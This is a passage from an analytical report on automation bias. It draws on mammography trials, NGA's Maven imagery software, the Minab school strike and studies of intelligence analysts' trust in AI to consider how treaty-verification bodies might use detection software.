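False alarms had the opposite effect. Of the cancer-free mammograms that the software wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 21% without the software and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example with three false marks. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious without the software, but only two did with the marks on screen.

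Both changes could have a simpler explanation than automation bias. If the readers had just become less willing to call women back in the second session, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. The design can't exclude this because the unaided session always came first. The eye-tracking is some evidence against it, since Hall reports that the readers' search changed only on cases where the software was wrong. But pauses fell by only about 6%, while the readers missed almost half of the cancers they had previously found. They may have looked at some of these and judged them harmless because the software had not marked them.

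We can use these figures to repeat the Sandia section's break-even estimate for professionals. With *u* = 0.71 and *r* = 0.39, the software must mark about 52% of all targets before the reader and software together find as many as the reader alone. The real threshold is probably higher, because people would find many of the marked cancers anyway. Unlike the Sandia estimate, this one compares the same people, with and without the aid, on the same targets the software missed.

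Software can still help overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked the eye movements of 12 screening radiologists. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that they detected cancer more accurately with AI and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. Taib and colleagues filled their test with the software's mistakes, so their result describes what happens when the software is wrong, not how often it is wrong.

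### How far experience protects

Experience seems to protect readers from wrong marks more than from missing ones, and even that protection is uneven. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

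Experts were less affected by false marks in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. False marks reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without the marks. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on experts.

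The kind of advice may explain part of the contrast. A reader can check a mark on an artery by looking at the artery, but a suspicion rating involves more judgment and gives the reader no single spot to inspect. Similarly, a safeguards analyst can check software's outline of a supposed cooling tower more easily than its rating of a whole site as "probably undeclared enrichment".

Explanations may help somewhat. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated AI output and showed some readers heat maps of the image areas the AI's answer was based on. Heat maps reduced biased decisions among junior readers from 42% to 20%. Senior readers still made a biased decision in about one manipulated case in six.

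Skill also affects how much people gain from correct advice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Average accuracy, measured as agreement with a panel of five experts, rose only from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more. A difference of one standard deviation in how well confidence matched accuracy was associated with an extra gain of about half a percentage point, as large as the average gain.

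These are correlations, and the second is statistically uncertain in several of the paper's alternative analyses. But it makes sense that people who know when they are likely to be wrong can tell when to take advice. People usually learn this about themselves by finding out how their past judgments turned out, and verification analysts seldom get that feedback.

### Reading before or alongside the software

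In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. He calls this the easiest available protection against anchoring, the tendency to shift one's judgment toward an answer one has already seen. The experiments only partly support this advice.

Kneusel and Mozer describe a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues that favours showing marks only after a first interpretation. Marks that appeared together with the image made radiologists miss more unmarked targets. Delaying the marks until after a first interpretation left them with little effect, which removes the harm but also most of the benefit.

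In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran a fuller comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and judged whether each of 33 possible findings was present. One group saw the AI's confidence scores and flags alongside the X-ray. The other entered provisional answers before seeing the AI's output and could then revise them. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 earlier readers had reported it, and they chose images on which those readers disagreed.

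Radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice rarely changed that answer, and they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was more accurate than the participants, so much of the advice they resisted was good. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start followed it more often but gained only slightly in accuracy, because they also accepted the AI's errors. The order made little difference for findings that threatened the animal's life. Answering first took no extra time, which surprised the researchers.

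Radiologists who answered first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The Sandia group's case for accepting more false alarms relies on such referrals. A verification department that makes analysts commit to an answer first may get fewer referrals, unless it requires one for every disagreement.

People revise their judgments more readily when the answer is a number. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants made an estimate, saw the AI's estimate, and then gave a final one. Their average weight on the AI's advice was 0.51, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. Time pressure increased the weight. Reading an image before seeing the machine's answer may therefore protect a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a building is new, better than an estimate of a plant's capacity.

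People can also revise a judgment for good or bad reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessments after seeing AI output. Some had overlooked a finding that the AI flagged, while others trusted the AI more than their own judgment. When they changed only their stated confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. An analyst's file should record the reason for each revision, because a reviewer would otherwise count deference to the AI as a second, independent confirmation.

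A rough calculation suggests that the better order depends on how many of the software's marks the reader accepts after searching alone. Suppose there are 100 targets, the reader alone finds 71, and the software marks 90. If the marks appear with the image, and the reader accepts all of them and finds 39% of the unmarked targets, they find 94 together. If the reader searches first, the software will have marked about 26 of the 29 targets the reader overlooked. The total is then 71 + 26*a*, where *a* is the share of those 26 marks that the reader accepts.

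| Order of work | Found if the software marks 90 | Found if it marks none |
|---|---|---|
| Marks appear with the image | 94 | 39 |
| Reader searches first, then accepts every correct mark | 97 | 71 |
| Reader searches first, then accepts half | 84 | 71 |
| Reader searches first, then accepts a fifth | 76 | 71 |

The 71% and 39% come from Taib's readers, and the other figures are assumptions. Searching first is much safer against an evader who defeats the software. But on ordinary targets it is better only if the reader accepts more than about 88% of the correct marks on targets they overlooked, which is doubtful because revisions were rare at Mars.

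A verification body could avoid the problem by keeping everything the first reader reported and sending any remaining flags to someone else, who has no earlier answer to defend. That could bring the total close to 97, though the second person would have to work through all the remaining false alarms. The method also doesn't reduce searching, so it suits images that somebody would open anyway, such as those of declared sites, but can't help with the many that nobody has time to open.

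### The Swedish MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The country's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used software partly to decide how many should read each one. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

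Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the best available measure of what screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The detection rates below come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

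| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it showed this. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference, 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without, could easily be chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

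The gain in sensitivity has stronger statistical support and comes mostly from the extra cancers found. The detection rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have become apparent within two years. Finding them early may still help the women concerned, but the rise in sensitivity overstates how many dangerous misses the method prevented.

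The trial can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. It doesn't conflict with Taib's results, because doing badly on cancers the software misses has little overall effect if the software misses few. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* discusses the trial alongside two other prospective trials. One replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found 4% more cancers; the other added AI to single reading in South Korea and found 14% more. The review advises against averaging the three because they addressed different questions. England began a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

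### Where treaty work differs from cancer screening

MASAI's division of labour could carry over to verification. A safeguards department might assign one analyst to images with low scores and two to those with high scores, and so save time without leaving any image unread. This would apply only to the images the department has the capacity to open. MASAI had at least one radiologist read every scan, so its results don't support a system in which people see only what the software flags.

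Unlike a tumour, a state that hides a facility can study commercial software of the same type and arrange the site to get a low score. Under MASAI's rule, that site would go to a single reader, who might also look less carefully after seeing the score. For such a state, the relevant figure is closer to the 39% from Taib's study than to MASAI's 80.5%. The department could reduce the state's advantage by sending some randomly chosen low-score images to a second reader and hiding the score until the first reader has answered.

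Radiologists also eventually learn what they missed, because an overlooked cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years. Researchers can therefore test whether detection software helps. Pesapane recalls that US clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection, with public reimbursement, before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. Safeguards analysts may never learn that they overlooked a nuclear facility, so a tool that made their judgments worse could stay in use indefinitely.

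A department could partly make up for this by repeating Taib's experiment on its own staff. It would take images of known facilities, remove the software's marks from some of them, and compare how many of the unmarked facilities analysts find with the software switched on and off. If half the analysts did the aided session first, the test would also avoid the weakness in Taib's design. The radiologist Paola Clauser, quoted by Hall, recommends that each screening centre regularly check its AI on cases representative of its own population. But a verification body can't assemble a representative set of hidden facilities, because it knows only the ones that somebody has found.

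## Maven and the work of US imagery analysts

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) studies satellite and aerial images for the US military and government. In 2017 its director, Robert Cardillo, announced that the agency intended to automate 75% of its image analysis. NGA produced 12 million images and 50 million indexed observations that year. Its analysts do similar work to safeguards analysts on a much larger scale, and they already use detection software routinely. Much of the evidence on how well the software works is secret, so what is publicly known comes largely from officials' speeches and press reports.

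### Two systems called Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to use machine learning in military work, starting with surveillance video. Its software detects, tags and tracks objects or people in images from aircraft and satellites. According to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), NGA took control of the imagery side in December 2022. In November 2023 Maven became a programme of record, with its own funding in the defence budget.

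The name Maven now covers two systems. NGA Maven is a set of models that find objects in images and video. Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is a platform on which military staff combine many kinds of data and plan strikes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the platform merged radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield during that war and helped match targets with units and weapons. By September 2026 the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

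It is harder to tell how close NGA has come to Cardillo's 75%. *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, a trade article from isstracker.pl, reports that AI models now automate large portions of imagery analysis. But Pierson, in *Sensing the Threat*, writes that analysts still scan images, identify objects and assess changes by hand, and treat machine output as advice. Pierson used to direct analysis at NGA, and the paper's information runs to January 2026. Neither account gives a percentage, and both could be true if models process most images while analysts still search the important ones themselves.

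### From image to report

Software may soon influence which images satellites take. NGA schedules satellite photography around the clock, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a service that will continuously suggest options to the people who choose what to photograph.

The models then process drone video and satellite images, including images from wide-area searches. In spring 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told The Cipher Brief that an object of interest fills about 0.02 per cent of a satellite image. A square of that size would be about a seventieth as wide as the image. Other countries are also trying to hide many of these objects.

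GovCIO's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* gives Whitworth's outline of the process. People label objects in existing images, and developers train a model on the labels. Running the model on new images, a step called inference, produces detections (NGA's word for flags) that analysts can use. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the agency ran inference, and that delays had improved by 80% in a year. This measure doesn't show whether the model misses fewer objects.

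Analysts see Maven's results on different screens, because NGA feeds detections into several other platforms and lets military partners use them in their existing tools. The satellite experiments with boxes and tints showed that the form of a mark affects what people overlook, so two commands using the same model could make different errors.

An analyst then decides whether a detection is right. Pierson explains that knowing an object is a tank is often enough for analysis, but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. For targeting, NGA must also validate model output across sensors, conditions and time. A safeguards analyst faces a similar gap between detecting a new building and establishing that it's a reactor hall.

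Only some of the analysts' corrections get back to the models. Analysts record what they see in a structured format, which NGA converts into training labels. The agency lists better conversion and more analyst feedback among its objectives, so it evidently isn't satisfied with either. It also buys labels. NGA planned a labelling effort worth more than $700 million, and in August 2026 Edwards reported in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* that two contractors were expanding such work for the agency. According to Pierson, approval processes also freeze a model at the version officials approved, and secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining. An analyst may therefore have to correct the same mistake repeatedly.

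An analyst who rejects a detection creates a negative example, but an object the model missed gets labeled only if somebody finds it another way, usually by scanning the image. If analysts largely stop scanning, NGA will need another source of labels for missed objects.

NGA has a pilot programme to accredit AI models. In Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*, Whitworth described it as an evaluation of a program's "model development and test procedures". By that description, accreditation covers how developers build and test a model but not how well analysts perform when using it, which Sandia's experiments suggest is a separate question.

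Some products now leave the agency without a person's review. In June 2025 Whitworth announced a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), for products that no person worked on. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label shows whether software interpreted the image or distributed the product, and such products circulate at the highest levels of government. NGA did not publish the label's full text. Whitworth also said that a person may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and safety of navigation.

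The label tells readers that no analyst has reviewed the finding, so they become the first people to check it. A commander can ask questions, as Whitworth intended, but may have neither the original image nor an analyst's training. If a staff officer copies the finding into a briefing without the label, the next reader will assume that an analyst reviewed it.

### How often models and analysts are right

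Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%, according to 2024 Pentagon data published by Bloomberg and cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

The 84% is an overall rate, so it isn't a fair comparison for Maven's 30% in bad weather, when people also see less. The rates also leave out false alarms, which are needed to calculate sensitivity. Computer vision has improved quickly since 2024, so 60% probably understates what current models can do. NGA lists "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance among the things Maven has helped with, and Pierson refers to models that outperform people working alone, but neither gives figures.

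A model that is worse than an analyst can still be worth using if there are more images than analysts have time to open. Suppose analysts open a fraction *f* of the images and identify 84% of the objects in them, while the model processes every image and identifies 60%. If the objects are spread evenly across the images, analysts and the model find the same number when 0.84*f* = 0.60, so *f* is about 71%. If analysts can open fewer images than that, the model finds more objects. In practice, analysts open the most promising images first, which lowers the break-even point.

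If analysts can open every image, the same model could make them worse at finding objects. If it correctly marks 60% of the objects and an analyst accepts all of those marks, the analyst must still find 60% of the unmarked objects to reach 84% overall (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84). Many of Sandia's groups and the breast-screening readers fell short of that. The objects that Maven misses may also be harder to find. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

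### Seconds per decision

In May 2025, Whitworth said that Army leaders wanted to use Maven to help units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour to choose or dismiss targets (Breaking Defense, 2025). One person making these decisions in sequence would have 3.6 seconds for each. Ten people working in parallel would have 36 seconds for each, or 18 if two people had to examine every case.

The pace of 3.6 seconds per decision was a goal, not a measured rate, and a quick final decision can rest on much longer analysis. In Sandia's 2020 experiment, people needed 4.3 seconds to find a target in a simple image without help and under 2.9 seconds when it was correctly marked. In 3.6 seconds, then, a person can check a marked object in an easy image but can't search for what the model missed. Review at that speed can catch some false alarms but almost no misses. It may not catch many false alarms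 either, because time pressure made participants in the pathology experiment give the AI's advice more weight.

A rate from an actual war is less extreme. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven Smart System in the Iran campaign. The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of about one every 86 seconds over 24 hours. Several teams could have shared the work, and planners may have examined many of the sites before the war, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target.

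Imagery analysts face a larger number. MeriTalk (2025) quotes Whitworth on the "millions of detectors" that NGA gets a day, presumably a slip for detections. If "millions" means two million, the lowest number that fits the word, reviewing each one would take this much work every day:

| Time spent on each detection | Hours of work | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | 2,000 | 250 |
| 10 seconds | 5,556 | 694 |
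| 1 minute | 33,333 | 4,167 |
| 5 minutes | 166,667 | 20,833 |

NGA has about 14,500 civilian, military and contractor staff across all its jobs. Reviewing each detection for five minutes would take more people than that, and reviewing each for one minute would take more than a quarter of them.

Many detections probably show the same ship or aircraft in successive images, so analysts don't need to open every one. An analyst might read a daily count of aircraft at an airfield and open the images only when the count changes. That would catch a sudden error by the model but not one that repeats every day, such as always counting a decoy as an aircraft. So when an agency says that people review its detections, it matters whether they look at images or totals.

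### More images than people, or approval without review

NGA's argument for automation is mostly about the volume of data. Whitworth said in an interview carried by Audioboom that data from space had grown substantially over 15 years while the number of people assigned to interpret it had not. NGA is also preparing for the data reaching its analysts to nearly triple. Lopez, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, reports an older remark by Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, that analysts may spend up to half their time on familiar activity in places where everybody is already looking. Software could take over that monitoring so they could study unfamiliar activity elsewhere.

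Whitworth has said that analysts went through 40% more imagery in a year with Maven's help, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. If the analysts' hours stayed the same, each image received about 29% less of their time. The figure doesn't show whether this was a gain, because the software removed empty images, or a loss, because analysts looked less carefully at the rest.

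Pierson wants to go further and make machine detection the default, with analysts scanning by hand only when they can justify it. People would keep responsibility for interpretation and decisions. Pierson cites radiology as a model for this division of labour, but Taib's results with mammogram readers suggest limiting the machine default to images that nobody would otherwise open.

Critics worry that the person at the end of a fast process only approves what software has produced. Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, but Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps from generating a target to selecting it. The policy sets no minimum time for a person's decision.

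The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. NGA's argument is strongest for the first search through images that would otherwise go unseen, where even a weak model is useful. The critics' argument applies to the final decision, where a wrong answer can kill people. A verification body could accept both arguments by letting software search widely and guaranteeing inspectors a minimum amount of time with the underlying images before they act on a flag. Treaty bodies rarely need an answer within minutes, so the delay would be less of a problem for them than for an army.

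### Official findings and the Minab strike

No public official finding from 2025 or 2026 attributes a particular wrong identification to Maven. The *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, by the inspectors general of the Department of War and NGA, is classified. In an unclassified summary, the NGA inspector general credits the agency with significant progress in integrating Maven, but found that it had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's current and future AI capabilities. The inspector general recommended a documented process for integrating and fielding them, with milestones and a plan for sustaining them. The summary gives no error rates and doesn't discuss how well analysts check detections. In March 2026 the NGA inspector general began work on two alerts about NGA's support for targeting and for military commands,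 but their objectives are classified too.

Elsewhere in the Pentagon, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes this finding, which comes from a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

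The closest case to a documented misidentification is the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian base. Defense One reports that the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the fence separating it from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake.

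Some people already knew that the data were out of date. An analyst noted the changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the targeting system, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that information on potential targets was badly out of date, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

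Accounts of AI's role in the Minab school strike differ. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers had outdated information and, without comparing current satellite photos with older ones, had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the inquiry was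 still unpublished and AI's role unresolved on 23 October, and cites Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site.

If that report is right, the people who approved the strike made a commission error. Whether it was automation bias depends on what they would have done without Maven. Planners working by hand from the same outdated record might have chosen the same building. But if they would otherwise have compared old and new photographs, and skipped this because Maven had already produced the target, the charge of overreliance is fair. In either case, the reported problem was an old record, and nobody has shown that an image model mistook a school for a military building.

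A quick look at the marked building would not have exposed the mistake, because finding it required comparing photographs taken years apart. The site was also in the kind of familiar place that Kalweit hoped to leave to software. Records of a nuclear site's use can go out of date in the same way. A safeguards department could show the date of the underlying record beside each flag and require a comparison with the latest image before anyone acts on the flag.

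Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This may well help, because software can compare old and new images for far more database entries than people can. But reviewers may take the lack of a warning as proof that a record is current. Warnings are also of little use if commanders can bypass them to save time, as CNN's sources say they did before the Minab strike.

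## Which people overtrust or discount AI in intelligence work

The people who reviewed the Minab target reportedly had little reason to doubt the record. A more suspicious reviewer, or one who knew how the targeting system tended to behave, might still have looked for a newer photograph. A verification body chooses and trains its own analysts, so it needs to know who relies on AI too much, who relies on it too little, and whether training changes either.

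### What intelligence professionals remember

In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) collected accounts of times when intelligence professionals gained or lost trust in an AI system. They used the critical incident technique, in which an interviewer asks about a real event instead of general opinions. In *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, Dorton and Stanley (2024) print a shortened version of the interview. The interviewer first asks the person to name an AI technology they really trust or don't trust, and to identify the event that caused this. The interviewer then asks about training, the system's task and how serious a mistake would be, before spending most of the time on what happened.

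The sample was 29 people, one of whom described two incidents. The most common factors were explainability (whether users can understand what the system is doing and why) and performance, and most incidents involved at least two factors. In an early article on nine naval incidents, Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI*, explainability mattered in eight, including all five in which someone lost trust. Three of those five involved errors or false alarms.

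People who understood a system better didn't always trust it more. One collector of signals intelligence learned that a tool was good at pointing out signals worth a look but poor at classifying them, and used it accordingly.

In another incident, a junior sailor on watch aboard an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported an aerial threat. The officer in charge of the response nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat couldn't be there. The software labelled every object as the most dangerous thing it couldn't rule out, and the sailor didn't know about this setting. The software was working as programmed, but the sailor had made a commission error.

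The officer then lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to win it back. During that time the officer might have hesitated over a correct warning. If a safeguards department accepts more false alarms to reduce misses, as the Sandia group advises, everyone who receives the flags, including the inspectors, should know that.

Other people also affected how much interviewees trusted a system. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the 30 incidents and found 27 such influences. Ten concerned whether users or subject experts had helped develop the system, and seven concerned the people who supplied or labelled its data. One interviewee distrusted a model because the analysts who labelled its training data had not been allowed to answer "I don't know". In four cases, people outside the system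 confirmed or disputed its output. One user's trust increased when another intelligence cell confirmed that a threat the AI had identified was in the area.

Independent confirmation is a good reason to trust a system, and a stronger one than a colleague's endorsement. One naval analyst trusted a tool before using it because the analyst's new team already did. If nobody on that team had ever learned what the tool missed, their confidence was very little evidence that it was reliable.

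Timing also affects how much people trust AI output. One interviewee's group needed a month or longer to produce its own estimate after an AI system had already supplied one. By then the recipients had "latched on to the AI output", and the analysts had to tell them that their bosses had the wrong number. An international body could face the same problem if member states received a machine's estimate before the body's analysts had finished theirs.

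Interviews like these provide much more evidence about false alarms than about omission errors, because people can't describe a miss they never discovered. One of Dorton and Stanley's interviewees did explain that users had been catching misses by checking the raw data for faint signals the AI had missed, until a new version of the tool hid the raw data.

The accounts also don't record how often each system was right, so readers can't tell justified distrust from algorithm aversion. People may also be wrong about what influenced them. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports experiments in which experienced professionals received AI recommendations with more or less explanation. Those who got more explanation said they relied on the AI more, but their decisions showed no increase in reliance. They were more accurate but engaged with the AI only grudgingly. Letting people choose the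 level of explanation improved accuracy whichever level they chose, and reduced their dislike of the AI.

Hood also ran experiments in which members of the public judged film posters with an AI's advice. Hood made some participants feel inexpert, and they accepted more recommendations when the format changed between practice and the real task, for example from words to percentages. If this carries over to image analysis, new analysts may be most likely to accept an AI's recommendations just after their department changes its software.

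### The automation bias curve

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether knowledge of AI affects how readily people follow it. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. They answered, received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was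 right and gave no advice in some rounds.

The main measure was switching, the share of advised rounds in which a person changed their first answer, which averaged 23%. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice in a two-way choice would contradict a person's first answer in about half of the rounds. If people also switched only when the advice contradicted them, they gave way in almost half of those rounds. They might have followed the advice even more often if they had seen it before answering, because committing to an answer first made the radiologists in Mars's study less willing to follow AI.

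To measure background in AI, the researchers combined factual knowledge, familiarity (such as having heard or read about AI) and experience of using or programming it. Their statistical model predicted these switching rates when the advice came from an AI:

| Measure of background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
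| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, people with the least background are slightly averse to AI, those with a little rely on it too much, and those with the most rely on it about the right amount.

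The right-hand end of the curve is less certain than it appears in the table. For the combined measure, the published coefficients give 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the study's summary table, the same formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Strong factual knowledge was also very rare, as only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

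So a novice who distrusts AI and an expert who uses it well can switch answers at similar rates. A better measure is the share of switches that corrected a wrong identification. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Those with more background seem to have been better at judging when to defer to the AI, which is what a verification body would want from its analysts.

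Other factors had similar or smaller effects. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5. Among people advised by an AI, those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. People switched most often when advised by a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in training, they followed an AI more readily than a human.

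### Whether the public can stand in for analysts

Horowitz and Kahn give three reasons for surveying the public: relatively junior personnel would do this kind of identification, the public is often a good proxy for elites, and elites don't yet have decades of experience with AI that would make them decide differently.

The practice scores cast doubt on this. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing, although they had no time limit and could see the whole aircraft. A person who can hardly do a task has good reason to accept advice from a source described as well tested, so following it isn't necessarily automation bias. A trained analyst has more knowledge to weigh against the machine's advice.

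A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to a sample closer to the profession, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets switched roughly 40% less often. The paper gives two sets of rates that both show this difference, 14% against 23% in its summary tables and 6.5% against 11.6% in its text.

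The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI and were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. But they were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% correct in practice against 52% for the comparison group. In the original survey, people who did well in practice switched less, so skill at the task could account for much of the gap. The cadets also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar to everyone.

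Skill explains another result less obviously. Cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training (8.5% against 4.6%), whereas the comparison group switched about equally often for both (11.7% against 11.4%). The cadets seem to have paid attention to evidence about the adviser's quality, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them.

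Cadets aren't analysts, and neither experiment followed anyone over time. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that reliance changes over the life of a technology. Users first expect too much of it, and after it improves they may go through "trust gaps" in which it works better than they believe. This is plausible, but the survey compared different people at one moment, so it can't show that an analyst who relies on AI too much now will later rely on it less.

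A verification body therefore shouldn't use general knowledge of AI to decide whom to trust with flags. The sailor on the carrier needed to know one setting of one system. A more useful test would be whether analysts know their own software's threshold and typical mistakes, and can do the task without the software.

### Training analysts to recognise AI-generated images

In the CSET study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues list training as one way to reduce it. Sandia's specific warnings about misses had no measurable effect, but they were only a line or two of instructions. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested a longer course on a different problem, telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. Automated detectors are less accurate when someone crops, compresses or resizes an image, so analysts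 often have to judge for themselves.

The participants were 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each judged about 40 images, took a 30-minute remote course, and then judged about 40 more, for a total of 2,544 usable judgments. About half the images were real. The course used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones to point out typical flaws: impossible anatomy, waxy textures, objects that couldn't work, inconsistent shadows and culturally implausible scenes. It also showed that real photographs can contain odd details, such as compression marks.

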